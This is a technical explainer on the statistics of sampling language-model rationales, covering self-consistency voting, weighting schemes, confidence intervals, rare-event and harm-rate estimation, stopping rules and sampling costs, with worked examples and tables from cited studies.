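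Support can vary even within a family of models. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers quote an error message that rejects requests for log-probabilities from reasoning models, but report that GPT-5.1 still returned some. One found that GPT-5.1 accepted a request without an error but returned log-probabilities only if the request also set a second parameter. OpenAI also warns in its API reference that supported parameters differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. An evaluator should therefore check the current documentation for the exact model and send a test request to confirm that it returns log-probabilities.

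Counting is also the practical choice when there are too many possible answers to list, as with free text or computer programs. When both methods are available and the rationale usually determines the answer, counting is nearly as good.

### Self-consistency keeps only the most frequent answer

The first wide use of this sampling procedure was to get better answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) replaced the usual single greedy rationale with up to 40 sampled ones and returned the most frequent final answer. They described this as marginalising out the rationales.

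"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" gives the example of a 60-mile bike trip with one stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end, and asks for the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled rationales reached the correct answer, 25, by different steps. Across GSM8K, voting over the sampled answers raised the model's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%.

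Self-consistency calculates the counting estimate for every answer, returns the answer with the highest share and discards the shares. Its output is therefore a single answer whether 95% of runs agree or only 40% do. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was higher on questions where more of the runs agreed, so the discarded shares were informative.

Cai, Chang and Han (2023), in *Human-in-the-Loop through Chain-of-Thought*, used the answer shares to choose which rationales people should correct. They sampled five rationales per question from a GPT-3 model, calculated the entropy of the answers, and had people correct the rationales for the 40% of questions with the highest entropy. On AddSub, a set of simple arithmetic problems, the first sampled answer was right 97.6% of the time when all five answers agreed and 53.3% when they did not.

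### Why not weight each rationale by its probability?

The formula for the marginal weights each rationale by p(z|x), which may suggest giving more probable rationales a larger vote. Wang and colleagues tested several such schemes on PaLM-540B. A weighted sum scores each answer by adding up the probabilities of the full texts, rationale and answer, that gave it. The normalised version uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which removes the effect of length. A weighted average divides each answer's weighted sum by the number of runs that gave it. The table shows each method's accuracy in per cent on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems, and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday knowledge questions.

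| Method | GSM8K | SVAMP | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, one rationale | 56.5 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| Majority vote | 74.4 | 86.6 | 80.7 |
| Weighted sum, normalised | 74.1 | 86.8 | 80.7 |
| Weighted sum, unnormalised | 59.9 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Weighted average, unnormalised | 56.3 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| Weighted average, normalised | 22.1 | 40.5 | 52.1 |

The unnormalised weighted sum does badly because it counts each rationale's probability twice. Sampling already makes a probable rationale appear more often, and the weight then rewards it again. Suppose that ten different rationales, each with a probability of 0.07, lead to A, and that one rationale with a probability of 0.30 leads to B. Of 100 runs, about 70 end in A and 30 in B. With the weights, A scores 70 × 0.07 = 4.9 and B scores 30 × 0.30 = 9. The answer with a marginal probability of 0.30 wins. On average, the score of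 an answer is proportional to

Σ_z p(z,y|x)²,

where p(z,y|x) is the probability of writing rationale z and then answering y. The marginal is the same sum without the square. Weighting by probability would be correct only if each distinct rationale entered the sum once, however often the model had written it.

With real rationales the distortion can be much greater, because the probabilities of long texts differ by many orders of magnitude. The most probable run may then outweigh all the others, which would explain why the weighted sum scored only slightly better than greedy decoding on GSM8K.

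Normalising for length largely corrects this problem. Wang and colleagues found that the normalised probabilities were very close to each other, so the weighted sum became almost a plain vote. The weighted averages fail instead because they divide by the number of runs that gave each answer. This removes the answer's frequency, which is what estimates the marginal, so an answer that appeared once can beat one that appeared 30 times.

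Cai and colleagues repeated the comparison with five rationales per question and found much smaller differences. On GSM8K, the majority vote scored 61.6%, the unnormalised weighted sum 60.2% and the normalised one 59.2%. On AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test, the normalised sum scored 44.9% and the vote 44.1%. These figures come from their system with human corrections, so they test the weights less directly than the PaLM results do. Neither comparison gives a reason to prefer weighting by the probability of the text, and the double counting is a strong reason against it.

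### Sharpening the marginal

A vote needs answers that match. Two correct programs for the same task almost never consist of the same text, so each may receive a single vote. Arzhantsev and colleagues propose marginal sharpening for such cases. Instead of sampling an answer with its marginal probability, the method aims to sample it in proportion to a power of that probability:

p_K(y) = P(y)^K / Σ_y′ P(y′)^K.

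For K = 1 this is the marginal itself. In the running example, the probability of A is 0.692 for K = 1, 0.835 for K = 2 and 0.962 for K = 4. As K grows, the probability of the most frequent answer approaches 1, so self-consistency is the limiting case.

Marginal sharpening is a response to power sampling, which raises the probability of the whole text, p(z,y|x), to a power. With an exponent of 2, power sampling scores each answer by the sum of the squared probabilities of the texts that end in it, as the weighted vote does. In the example with eleven rationales, this would give B a probability of 0.65, although only 30% of ordinary runs end in B. Marginal sharpening adds up the probabilities of the ten rationales for A before squaring the total, which gives A a probability of 0.845.

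Nobody can compute P(y)^K exactly, but independent rationales provide a way to estimate it. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so

P(y)^K = E[p(y|x,z₁) × p(y|x,z₂) × … × p(y|x,z_K)].

The algorithm samples S groups of K rationales and then writes one answer for all of them, token by token. For each possible next token, it multiplies the token's probabilities after each of the K rationales in a group. It then adds these products across the groups, giving more weight to groups that make the answer so far more probable. Finally, it rescales the totals to sum to 1 and draws the next token from the resulting distribution.

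This is an approximation, because an exact method would also have to consider every way the answer might continue after each token. The researchers tested a more compute-intensive correction on programming problems with Qwen3-8B. Both versions produced usable code for 62 problems. The two programs were identical for 41 of these, differed only in variable names or imports for 15, and used the same logic in a different form for six. The version that takes less compute therefore seems adequate, at least for this task.

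The main experiments used three Qwen3 models with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy, in per cent, on MATH-500 and two programming benchmarks. The vote and marginal sharpening each used 32 rationales, which marginal sharpening treated as a single group.

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 84.5 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
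| Majority vote | 93.2 | 85.4 | 30.9 |
| Marginal sharpening | 92.4 | 87.8 | 34.3 |

Voting was slightly better in mathematics, where software can recognise equivalent answers. Marginal sharpening was better in programming, where software usually can't do this. The smaller models showed a similar pattern. Marginal sharpening was also far faster than power sampling. On HumanEval+ with Qwen3-4B, it took about three minutes per problem, while power sampling took 115. With 32 rationales in total, the way they were divided into groups made little difference.

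These results concern the quality of answers. If an evaluator wants to know how often the model gives each answer, any K above 1 exaggerates the lead of the most frequent one, for example by estimating 0.835 when the true probability is 0.692. With K = 1, each group contains one rationale, and the approximation becomes exact because the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to one. The algorithm then draws answers from the average of p(y|x,z) over the sampled rationales, the same distribution that the averaging estimator reports.

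## How many rationales must be sampled?

Counting answers and averaging probabilities both give the right result on average, but an estimate from only a few runs can be far off. The number of runs needed depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In the running example, five runs are usually enough to identify the more common answer, and about 330 are enough to measure its probability to within 0.05. An answer that appears once in 1,000 runs can take 100,000 runs to measure well. These figures assume that the runs are independent and that the evaluator chooses the number of runs in advance.

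### The cost of a given margin

As shown earlier, a single counted answer has a variance of P(1 − P), where P is its marginal probability. The variance of the average of n independent runs is n times smaller, so the standard error is

SE = √(P(1 − P)/n).

For A in the running example, P(1 − P) is 0.213. The standard error is 0.146 with ten runs and 0.046 with 100. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

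In large samples, the estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time. Setting 1.96 standard errors equal to a chosen margin m and solving for n gives

n = 1.96² P(1 − P)/m².

The evaluator doesn't know P beforehand, but P(1 − P) is at most 0.25, its value at P = 0.5, so a sample size chosen for P = 0.5 is large enough for any P.

This formula treats the error as normally distributed, which is only approximately true. Hoeffding's inequality avoids the approximation. For independent values between 0 and 1, the probability that their average misses its expected value by m or more is at most 2exp(−2nm²). Setting this to 0.05 gives

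n = ln(2/0.05)/(2m²) = 1.84/m².

| 95% margin | Runs for A in the running example | Runs if P = 0.5 | Runs by Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.10 | 82 | 97 | 185 |
| ±0.05 | 328 | 385 | 738 |
| ±0.01 | 8,188 | 9,604 | 18,445 |

Hoeffding's inequality roughly doubles the number of rationales required because it has to hold for every distribution of values between 0 and 1. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) calls the bound valid but loose when the target rate is small. In a simulation with a true error rate of 0.10 and 200 observations, the bound's average 95% upper limit was 0.187, compared with 0.143 for an exact binomial limit. The inequality is more useful for the averaging estimator, because exact binomial limits don't apply to terms that are probabilities rather than just zeros and ones.

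Averaging probabilities reduces the variance by only 9% in the running example, so a margin of ±0.05 still takes 298 rationales instead of 328.

### Intervals for small samples

With few runs, the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate can be badly wrong. When the true probability of A is 0.692, five runs all end in A 16% of the time. The estimate is then 1 and the estimated standard error is 0, so the interval contains only 1.

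Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals, which use the normal approximation justified by the central limit theorem (CLT), on simulated benchmark results. Even with 100 observations, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which both performed well in small samples. Their observations were answers to different questions, but the same mathematics applies to repeated runs of one question.

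The Wilson interval contains every value of P that would put the observed share within 1.96 of its own standard errors. Because the standard error comes from the candidate value of P and not from the observed share, it doesn't collapse when all the runs agree. With z = 1.96 and an observed share p̂, the limits are

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

If all five runs end in A, the interval is 0.57 to 1. If seven of ten runs end in A, the interval is 0.40 to 0.89, whereas the usual formula gives 0.42 to 0.98.

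The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that all values of P are equally likely. After k of n runs have ended in y, the updated distribution of P is a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For seven of ten runs, this is 0.39 to 0.89. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval guarantees at least 95% coverage, but Bowyer and colleagues consider it wider than necessary in practice.

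### Finding the most common answer

An evaluator who only wants to know which answer is most common can often stop much sooner. A five-run vote in the running example returns B if at least three runs end in B, which has probability

10 × 0.308³ × 0.692² + 5 × 0.308⁴ × 0.692 + 0.308⁵ = 0.174.

| Runs | Chance that the vote returns B | Standard error of the estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0.46 |
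| 5 | 17% | 0.21 |
| 25 | 2.2% | 0.092 |
| 101 | below 0.01% | 0.046 |

With 25 runs, the vote almost always gives the more probable answer, but the estimate of that answer's probability still has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.18. With two possible answers, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a wrong vote to at most exp(−2n(P − 0.5)²), where n is the number of runs and P is the probability of the more common answer. This bound falls exponentially as n grows, while the standard error of the estimate falls only in proportion to 1/√n.

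A few runs are enough for the vote here because A has a clear lead. If A had a probability of 0.51 and B 0.49, it would take about 6,800 runs to bring the chance of a wrong vote down to 5%.

### Mean accuracy on a benchmark

As noted earlier, one run per question is enough for an unbiased estimate of a benchmark score. Additional runs reduce only part of the remaining error. Let x_i be the model's probability of answering question i correctly. With N questions and K runs on each, the variance of the score is

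Var(score) = (1/N) [Var(x_i) + E[x_i(1 − x_i)]/K].

The first term in the brackets is the variance between questions, which exists because some questions are harder than others. The second is the average variance within a question, caused by different runs giving different answers. More runs shrink only the second term.

Miller considers a case where the success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance within a question is 1/6. Compared with one run per question, two runs reduce the total variance by a third, four by a half and six by five ninths. The reduction can never exceed two thirds, however many runs are used. The standard errors for a benchmark of 500 such questions are as follows.

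| Runs per question | Total runs | Standard error for all questions of this kind | Standard error for these 500 questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| 6 | 3,000 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.013 | 0 |

The last column leaves out the variance between questions, which is appropriate only if the evaluator cares about no other questions. Otherwise, it is better to use runs on new questions than on repeated ones. Running 1,000 questions once each gives a standard error of 0.016, the same as running 500 questions four times each, which takes twice as many runs.

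Repeated runs are more valuable when an evaluator compares two models on the same questions. Subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question removes much of the variation in difficulty, so a larger share of the remaining noise comes from differences between runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both kinds of noise for many pairs of models and found that noise between runs usually exceeded noise between questions.

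On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical comparison without pairing or repeated runs needs a difference of about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Either pairing the questions or averaging over repeated runs lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to 2 to 4 points. The main source of noise also depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise came from differences between runs at a temperature of 0.8 and from differences between questions at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the pattern may differ for judge scores or rates of behaviour.

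Repeated runs also make it easy to understate the standard error. Suppose an evaluator runs 500 questions ten times each, with difficulties spread as in Miller's case, and treats the results as 5,000 independent observations. This gives a standard error of 0.007, but the correct value is 0.014, because answering one question ten times provides little information about the other questions. The evaluator can get the correct value by averaging the ten runs for each question and calculating the standard error from the 500 averages.

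To predict whether more runs would help, an evaluator has to estimate the variance between questions and the variance within them separately. The variance of the question averages overestimates the variance between questions, because each average still contains noise from its K runs. With two runs per question in Miller's case, it would be 1/6 on average, twice the true value of 1/12. Wang corrects for this by calculating the variance within each question with K in the denominator, averaging it over the questions, dividing by K − 1, and subtracting the result. In a test on MATH-500 with five runs per question, the uncorrected estimate for the difference between two models had a typical error of 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. More questions don't help, because the error has the same direction on each of them and doesn't average out.

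### Rare answers

A margin of ±0.01 is useless for an answer with a probability of 0.001. The relevant measure is the relative standard error, which is the standard error divided by P:

SE/P = √((1 − P)/(nP)).

For a relative error of 10%, n must be about 100(1 − P)/P. That is 45 runs for A in the running example, 225 for B, and 99,900 for an answer with a probability of 0.001. For a rare answer, the evaluator needs enough runs to see it about 100 times. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calculates that a one-in-a-billion event would need about 10¹¹ runs for the same precision.

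Often the evaluator never sees the answer at all. The chance of this is (1 − P)^n, and the largest P that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing nothing satisfies (1 − P)^n = 0.05. The 95% upper limit is therefore

P_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 100 runs, the exact limit is 0.0295 and the approximation 0.03. For ten runs they are 0.26 and 0.30.

Medical researchers use the same formula for side effects that have not yet occurred. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the example of a treatment meant to prevent hearing loss from a cancer drug. If none of seven patients loses hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the true rate is below 31%. This result justifies further study but is far from showing that the treatment works perfectly.

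A language model that produces no harmful output in 3,000 runs could still have a rate of one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 harmful outputs in a million uses. The interval also cannot show that the behaviour is possible. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the exact binomial interval has a lower limit of zero when no harmful output appears, and that raising this limit can take a very large sample.

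Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much an evaluator should update after trying to provoke harmful behaviour and finding none. Suppose the evaluator wants to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. After 520 independent trials without harm, the odds in favour of the higher rate fall by a factor of about 14. If the rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.3. A clean result is therefore much weaker evidence about rare failures than about common ones. Trials that share a weakness, such as many versions of one prompt, provide less evidence than these figures suggest.

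### Why averaging probabilities can mislead about rare answers

As the previous section showed, averaging and counting both usually miss a rare answer whose probability comes from a few unusual rationales. When this happens, averaging can be more misleading than counting if the answer has a small but nonzero probability under the other rationales.

Suppose one rationale in 1,000 leads the model to give answer y with probability 0.9, and y has probability 0.0001 after all the others. The marginal probability of y is then about 0.001. An evaluator who samples 100 rationales will see none of the unusual ones 90% of the time, and will estimate 0.0001, a tenth of the true value. In most of the other cases the sample includes exactly one unusual rationale, and the estimate is 0.0091, about nine times the true value. The estimates are correct on average, but hardly any individual estimate is close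 to the true value.

*Variational Inference for Monte Carlo Objectives* (Mnih and Rezende, 2016) describes this problem for hidden-variable models in general. When most values of the hidden variable explain an observation poorly, the average usually greatly underestimates the observation's probability and occasionally substantially overestimates it.

The low estimates are especially misleading because they look precise. All 100 probabilities are 0.0001, so the calculated standard error is zero. The counting estimator would usually return 0 from the same rationales, which would at least prompt the evaluator to report an upper limit of 0.03. Averaging also needs about 81,000 rationales to reach a relative error of 10%, not many fewer than the 100,000 needed for counting.

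### An evaluation with 10,000 outputs per query

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled enough outputs to detect fairly rare behaviour. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, such as one for help with a deceptive email to obtain banking details, without special wording to get around safety training. They sampled 10,000 outputs per request at a temperature of 1 and used a judge model to identify the harmful ones.

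With one greedy output per request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled outputs, it responded harmfully at least once to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Two of the models also switched order once there were 1,000 samples per request.

The larger percentages are the share of requests with at least one harmful output, which can only grow as the number of samples increases, and not rates of harmful behaviour. The rate for a single request is the number of harmful outputs divided by 10,000, and its error bars follow from the formulas above. The table gives Wilson intervals, except in the first row, which gives the one-sided limit for zero events.

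| Harmful outputs observed in 10,000 | 95% interval for the rate, per 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.2 to 5.7 |
| 10 | 5.4 to 18 |
| 100 | 82 to 121 |

One harmful output in 10,000 shows that the rate is above zero but leaves it uncertain by a factor of about 30. With 100 harmful outputs, the rate is known to within about 20%. These margins of error apply whether or not the outputs include rationales, as long as each output is sampled independently.

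They don't include errors by the judge, which matter more as the behaviour gets rarer. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000, it would flag at least one output for 63% of entirely safe requests. A claim about a rate this low therefore needs both a large sample and someone to check the flagged outputs.

The choice of test requests also adds uncertainty. If the 313 requests are a random sample of similar ones, the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B has a 95% margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Sampling more outputs for the same requests would not reduce this margin.

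Common behaviours need far fewer runs. In the hiring experiment by Macar and colleagues, 100 runs per prompt gave each prompt's invitation rate to within about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that a decision varies, but not to detect a shift of a few points between two prompts.

### Logarithms and entropy are biased in small samples

The logarithm of a finite-sample average is too low on average, as noted earlier, and a series expansion shows by how much. For an estimate P̂ close to P, the logarithm is approximately

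ln P̂ ≈ ln P + (P̂ − P)/P − (P̂ − P)²/(2P²).

The second term averages to zero because P̂ is unbiased. The average of (P̂ − P)² is the variance of the estimate, V/n, where V is the variance of a single run's contribution. This leaves a bias of about

−V/(2nP²).

*SUMO* (2020), a paper on hidden-variable models, uses the same kind of expansion to analyse how the bias shrinks as the sample grows.

With the averaging estimator in the running example, V is 0.194 for both answers. With ten rationales, the bias for A is about −0.02, which is small compared with the true logarithm of −0.37. P² is smaller for B, so the formula gives a larger bias of −0.10. The exact bias for B is −0.15, because ten rationales are too few for the approximation to be accurate. With 100 rationales, the bias for B is only about −0.01.

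Individual estimates have lopsided errors too. *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2015) points out that the logarithm of a positive, unbiased estimate exceeds the true logarithm by more than b with probability at most e^(−b), so an estimate is more than ten times too large at most 10% of the time. No similar limit applies to estimates that are too low. In the example with one unusual rationale in 1,000, the estimate was ten times too low in 90% of samples.

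The counting estimator has a worse problem because it assigns a probability of 0 to any answer that never appears, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. B never appears in 2.5% of ten-run samples. One question with such an estimate makes the average log-probability over a benchmark minus infinity.

A common remedy is to add one imaginary run for each of the m possible answers, which makes the estimate (k + 1)/(n + m). This keeps the logarithm finite, but the added runs can dominate the result. With two possible answers and no occurrences in 100 runs, the smoothed estimate is 1/102, or about 0.01, which is about ten times too high if the true probability is 0.001. For a rare answer, reporting the count and the upper limit is more informative.

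Estimated entropy is also too low on average, as the previous section noted. Expanding the entropy around the true probabilities gives an average error of

−Σ_y Var(P̂(y))/(2P(y)) = −Σ_y (1 − P(y))/(2n) = −(m − 1)/(2n) nats,

where m is the number of answers with a probability above zero. The last step holds because the probabilities add up to one. With 16 runs, the bias is −0.28 nats for ten possible answers, compared with only −0.03 nats for the two in the running example. The approximation is poor if some of the answers are so rare that they are unlikely to appear in the sample.

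The bias can also distort comparisons between stages of a rationale. Suppose ten answers are possible at the start and only one at the end. The entropy estimated from 16 runs is then about 0.28 nats too low at the start and correct at the end, so the estimated drop in entropy understates how much uncertainty the rationale removed.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues mainly measured the correlation, along a rationale, between answer entropy and the surprisal of the correct answer. To check whether their results depended on the sample size, they repeated the analysis for four models on 100 GSM8K questions, with 32 continuations at each point instead of 16. The correlations changed by between 0.02 and 0.09 and all stayed clearly positive. This check supports their conclusion about the direction of the relationship more than it supports any particular entropy value, because the correlation can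 stay positive even when the entropy estimates are biased.

An evaluator can add (m − 1)/(2n) back to the estimate, but has to guess m. Counting only the answers that appeared makes the correction too small. Doubling the number of runs halves the bias and shows how large it was.

Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the biases in logarithms and entropy, because each bias has the same sign on every question. A benchmark of 10,000 questions with 16 runs each would give a precise average entropy that is still too low.

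### Tokens and money

The cost of generating n rationales is

cost = n × L × c,

where L is the average length in tokens and c the price per token. Length can matter as much as the number of runs. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues limited each generation to 600 tokens, while Qwen3-8B used 11,394 on average for competition problems in the experiment described earlier. The table shows the cost for one question at these two lengths, assuming a round price of $10 per million output tokens and ignoring the cost of reading the question. At $5 or $20 per million, all the figures would halve or double.

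| Task | Runs | Cost at 600 tokens per run | Cost at 11,394 tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-run vote | 5 | $0.03 | $0.57 |
| Probability of A to within ±0.05 | 328 | $2 | $37 |
| Probability of A to within ±0.01 | 8,188 | $49 | $933 |
| Probability of 0.001 with 10% relative error | 99,900 | $599 | $11,383 |

For a 500-question benchmark with the longer rationales, one run per question costs about $57 and is enough for an unbiased estimate of mean accuracy. Measuring each question's answer probability to within 0.05 would cost about $18,700 if every question were like the running example.

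## Can the same precision be had with fewer rationales?

At the prices assumed above, measuring each answer probability to within 0.05 on a 500-question benchmark could cost about $18,700, so a method that halved the number of rationales would be valuable. Researchers have proposed many ways to save samples, but most of them find the most frequent answer sooner or make the final answer more accurate, and several distort the estimated probabilities.

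### Stopping when the votes look decisive

The simplest saving is to stop sampling once one answer is clearly ahead. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, proposed a rule that works as follows:

1. Run the model once more and count the votes for the leading answer, v₁, and for the runner-up, v₂.
2. Let θ be the leader's true share of the votes that go to these two answers. If all values of θ were equally likely beforehand, θ now follows a beta distribution with parameters v₁ + 1 and v₂ + 1.
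3. Calculate the probability that θ is above 0.5.
4. If it exceeds 0.95, or if the model has run 40 times, stop and return the leader. Otherwise go back to step 1.

The probability in step 3 equals the chance that v₁ + v₂ + 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most v₁ heads. At three votes to none, this probability is 15/16, or 0.94, so sampling continues. At four to none, it is 31/32, or 0.97, and sampling stops. If one run gives a different answer, the leading answer needs six votes for sampling to stop.

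Across 17 datasets and three models, the rule needed 3.3 times fewer runs on average than using a fixed number, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1%. GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 10 runs per question instead of 40, and the smaller Vicuna-13B averaged 21.7.

The rule finds the leading answer with fewer runs but overstates that answer's probability. The table shows the rule applied to the running example, with a cap of ten runs to keep the arithmetic short.

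| How sampling ends | Chance | Share of runs that gave A |
|---|---|---|
| A leads 4–0 | 0.229 | 1.00 |
| A leads 6–1 | 0.135 | 0.86 |
| Ten runs without an earlier stop | 0.624 | 0.63 on average |
| B leads 6–1 | 0.002 | 0.14 |
| B leads 4–0 | 0.009 | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.737 |

The true value is 0.692. Sampling stops early when the count is lopsided by chance, and continues when later runs could still even it out. Each short, lopsided sample counts as much in the average as a full sample of ten. Over many repetitions, the total number of A answers divided by the total number of runs would still be 0.692.

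An evaluator can correct the bias by using the order of the answers. The first run is an unbiased but very noisy estimate of P(A). Averaging it over every order that could have led to the same stopping point keeps it unbiased and makes it less noisy. If sampling stopped at six As and one B, the B must have come in the first four runs, because sampling would otherwise have stopped at 4–0. Three of the four possible orders begin with A, so the corrected estimate is 0.75 instead of 0.86. A simpler method is to use a few pilot runs to choose n, discard them, and estimate the probability from n new runs.

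The threshold of 0.95 doesn't limit the error rate to 5% either, because the rule checks the votes after every run, which gives it many chances to stop by accident. If two answers are equally likely, it stops and picks one within seven runs 19% of the time. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) classifies it as one of the rules that relax theoretical guarantees for better practical performance.

Later work has extended the rule in ways that can change what the votes measure. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) applies it to votes pooled from written rationales and from programs that compute the answer, so the vote shares describe a mixture of the two processes, not the marginal of either. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) replaces the uniform assumption in step 2 with prior information about how answer frequencies are usually distributed.

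### Stopping rules with guarantees

Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, developed a rule whose error guarantee holds whenever sampling stops. The evaluator first names a candidate answer r, without using the runs that will test it. An imaginary gambler then starts with a wealth of 1 and bets a fraction λ of it on r against a rival answer a in every run. After N_r runs that end in r and N_a that end in a, the gambler's wealth is

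(1 + λ)^N_r × (1 − λ)^N_a.

If a is at least as probable as r, this wealth doesn't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Large wealth is therefore evidence for r, however often the evaluator checks. With an error limit of 5%, the rule requires the wealth against the strongest rival, averaged over several values of λ, to reach 60. It also requires a lower limit on the probability of r to exceed an upper limit on the probability of any answer that has not yet appeared.

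The guarantee can require more runs than a simple vote. In the running example, a gambler who knew the best value of λ would need roughly 55 runs to reach a wealth of 60, whereas a vote with the number of runs fixed in advance at 25 is wrong only 2.2% of the time. The rule needs few runs when the model nearly always gives the same answer. On ER-REASON, a set of emergency-room cases, it certified Qwen3-30B's leading answer at least 98% of the time after about 12 runs on average.

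Ota and colleagues designed the rule to certify the most frequent answer, not to estimate its probability. But the lower limit on the probability of r is valid at every point in the sampling, so an evaluator can report it when sampling stops. With the 5% setting, the chance that this limit ever exceeds the true marginal probability is at most 1.7%.

Some questions are too close to settle within any reasonable budget, so *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows the procedure to leave questions unanswered. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, it drew 22.3% fewer samples than a fixed eight per question but left 18.8% of the questions unanswered. These figures come from a mode without proven error limits, because the certified mode could not reach a decision at such small budgets. Averaging agreement over only the answered questions would also make the model look more consistent than it is, because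 the close questions tend to be the ones left out.

With access to log-probabilities, a stopping rule can use the full distribution p(y|x,z) after each rationale instead of one sampled answer. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Adaptive Self-Consistency* that, in the long run, such a rule never needs more rationales than one that counts sampled answers, and that it saves none if each rationale fully determines the answer. In the running example, it would save about 8% of the rationales.

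Huang and colleagues report savings of 46% to 96% on MMLU-Redux, but they first divided the answer logits by 4 to 32, which makes the answer probabilities much flatter than the model's own. At the natural temperature, they measured how often each rule identified the most frequent answer within 128 rationales. For Qwen3-1.7B, their rule succeeded 90.8% of the time and a version of CITE 89.3%. The difference was larger for Llama-3.2-1B, at 56.6% against 37.5%. The extra information is thus most useful for models whose answers are still uncertain after a rationale.

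### Weighting votes by confidence

Another approach gives some runs more votes than others. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, sample m rationales with their answers and obtain a confidence score c_i for each. They convert the scores to weights,

w_i = exp(c_i/T) / Σ_j exp(c_j/T),

and return the answer with the largest total weight. T controls how much confidence matters. When it is very large, all weights are equal and the method is an ordinary vote. When it is close to zero, the single most confident run decides.

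The best score came from asking the model whether its answer was correct and reading the probability it gave to "yes". Averaged over nine open models and four benchmarks, ten weighted runs were as accurate as 18.6 unweighted ones, which is 46% fewer runs. With five weighted runs, the reduction was 41%. The researchers tuned T on held-out questions. Scoring took little extra computation because the model had already processed the rationale and needed only about 20 more tokens of prompt and one token of output.

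Scoring each rationale in a separate call uses far more tokens. In *VecCISC*, Petullo, George and colleagues (2026) found that such calls used 77% of all tokens. They grouped similar rationales and scored one from each group, which cut the scoring tokens by 36%. They report a 47% saving for the whole procedure, but a 36% cut in 77% of the tokens would save about 28%.

Weighting changes the quantity being estimated. As the number of runs grows, the weighted share of answer y approaches

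P(y) × E[w|y] / E[w],

where E[w|y] is the average weight of runs that end in y and E[w] is the average over all runs. Suppose runs that end in A have an average weight of 0.6 in the running example and runs that end in B have 0.9. The weighted share of A is then 0.60 instead of 0.692, and more runs only make the wrong number more precise. If B's average weight were more than 2.25 times A's, B would win the vote. Ota and colleagues recognise this in their own weighted version of CITE, which certifies the answer with the greatest weighted probability instead of the most frequent one.

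Even a well-calibrated confidence score may not improve the vote. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that a spoken-style yes/no rating had the lowest calibration error of their four scores, 0.005, but saved only 10% of runs. The probability of "yes" had a higher error, 0.030, but saved 46%. They explain this with the example of a model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones. Scoring every answer to an easy question 0.95 and every answer to a hard one 0.05 would be perfectly calibrated, but all answers to the same question would get the same weight. Weighting helps only when the score separates right from wrong answers to the same question. In some other tests, no confidence weighting has beaten a plain vote.

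### Adding up distinct rationales

Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, start from the squared error of an estimated probability P̂(y) as a prediction of whether y is correct. Let c be 1 if y is correct and 0 if it isn't. For an unbiased estimate,

E[(P̂(y) − c)²] = E[(P̂(y) − P(y))²] + (P(y) − c)².

The first term is the estimation error, which comes from having too few samples and can be removed by better sampling. The second is the model error, which remains even if the marginal probability is known exactly. If A is correct in the running example, ten counted runs give an estimation error of 0.021 and a model error of 0.095.

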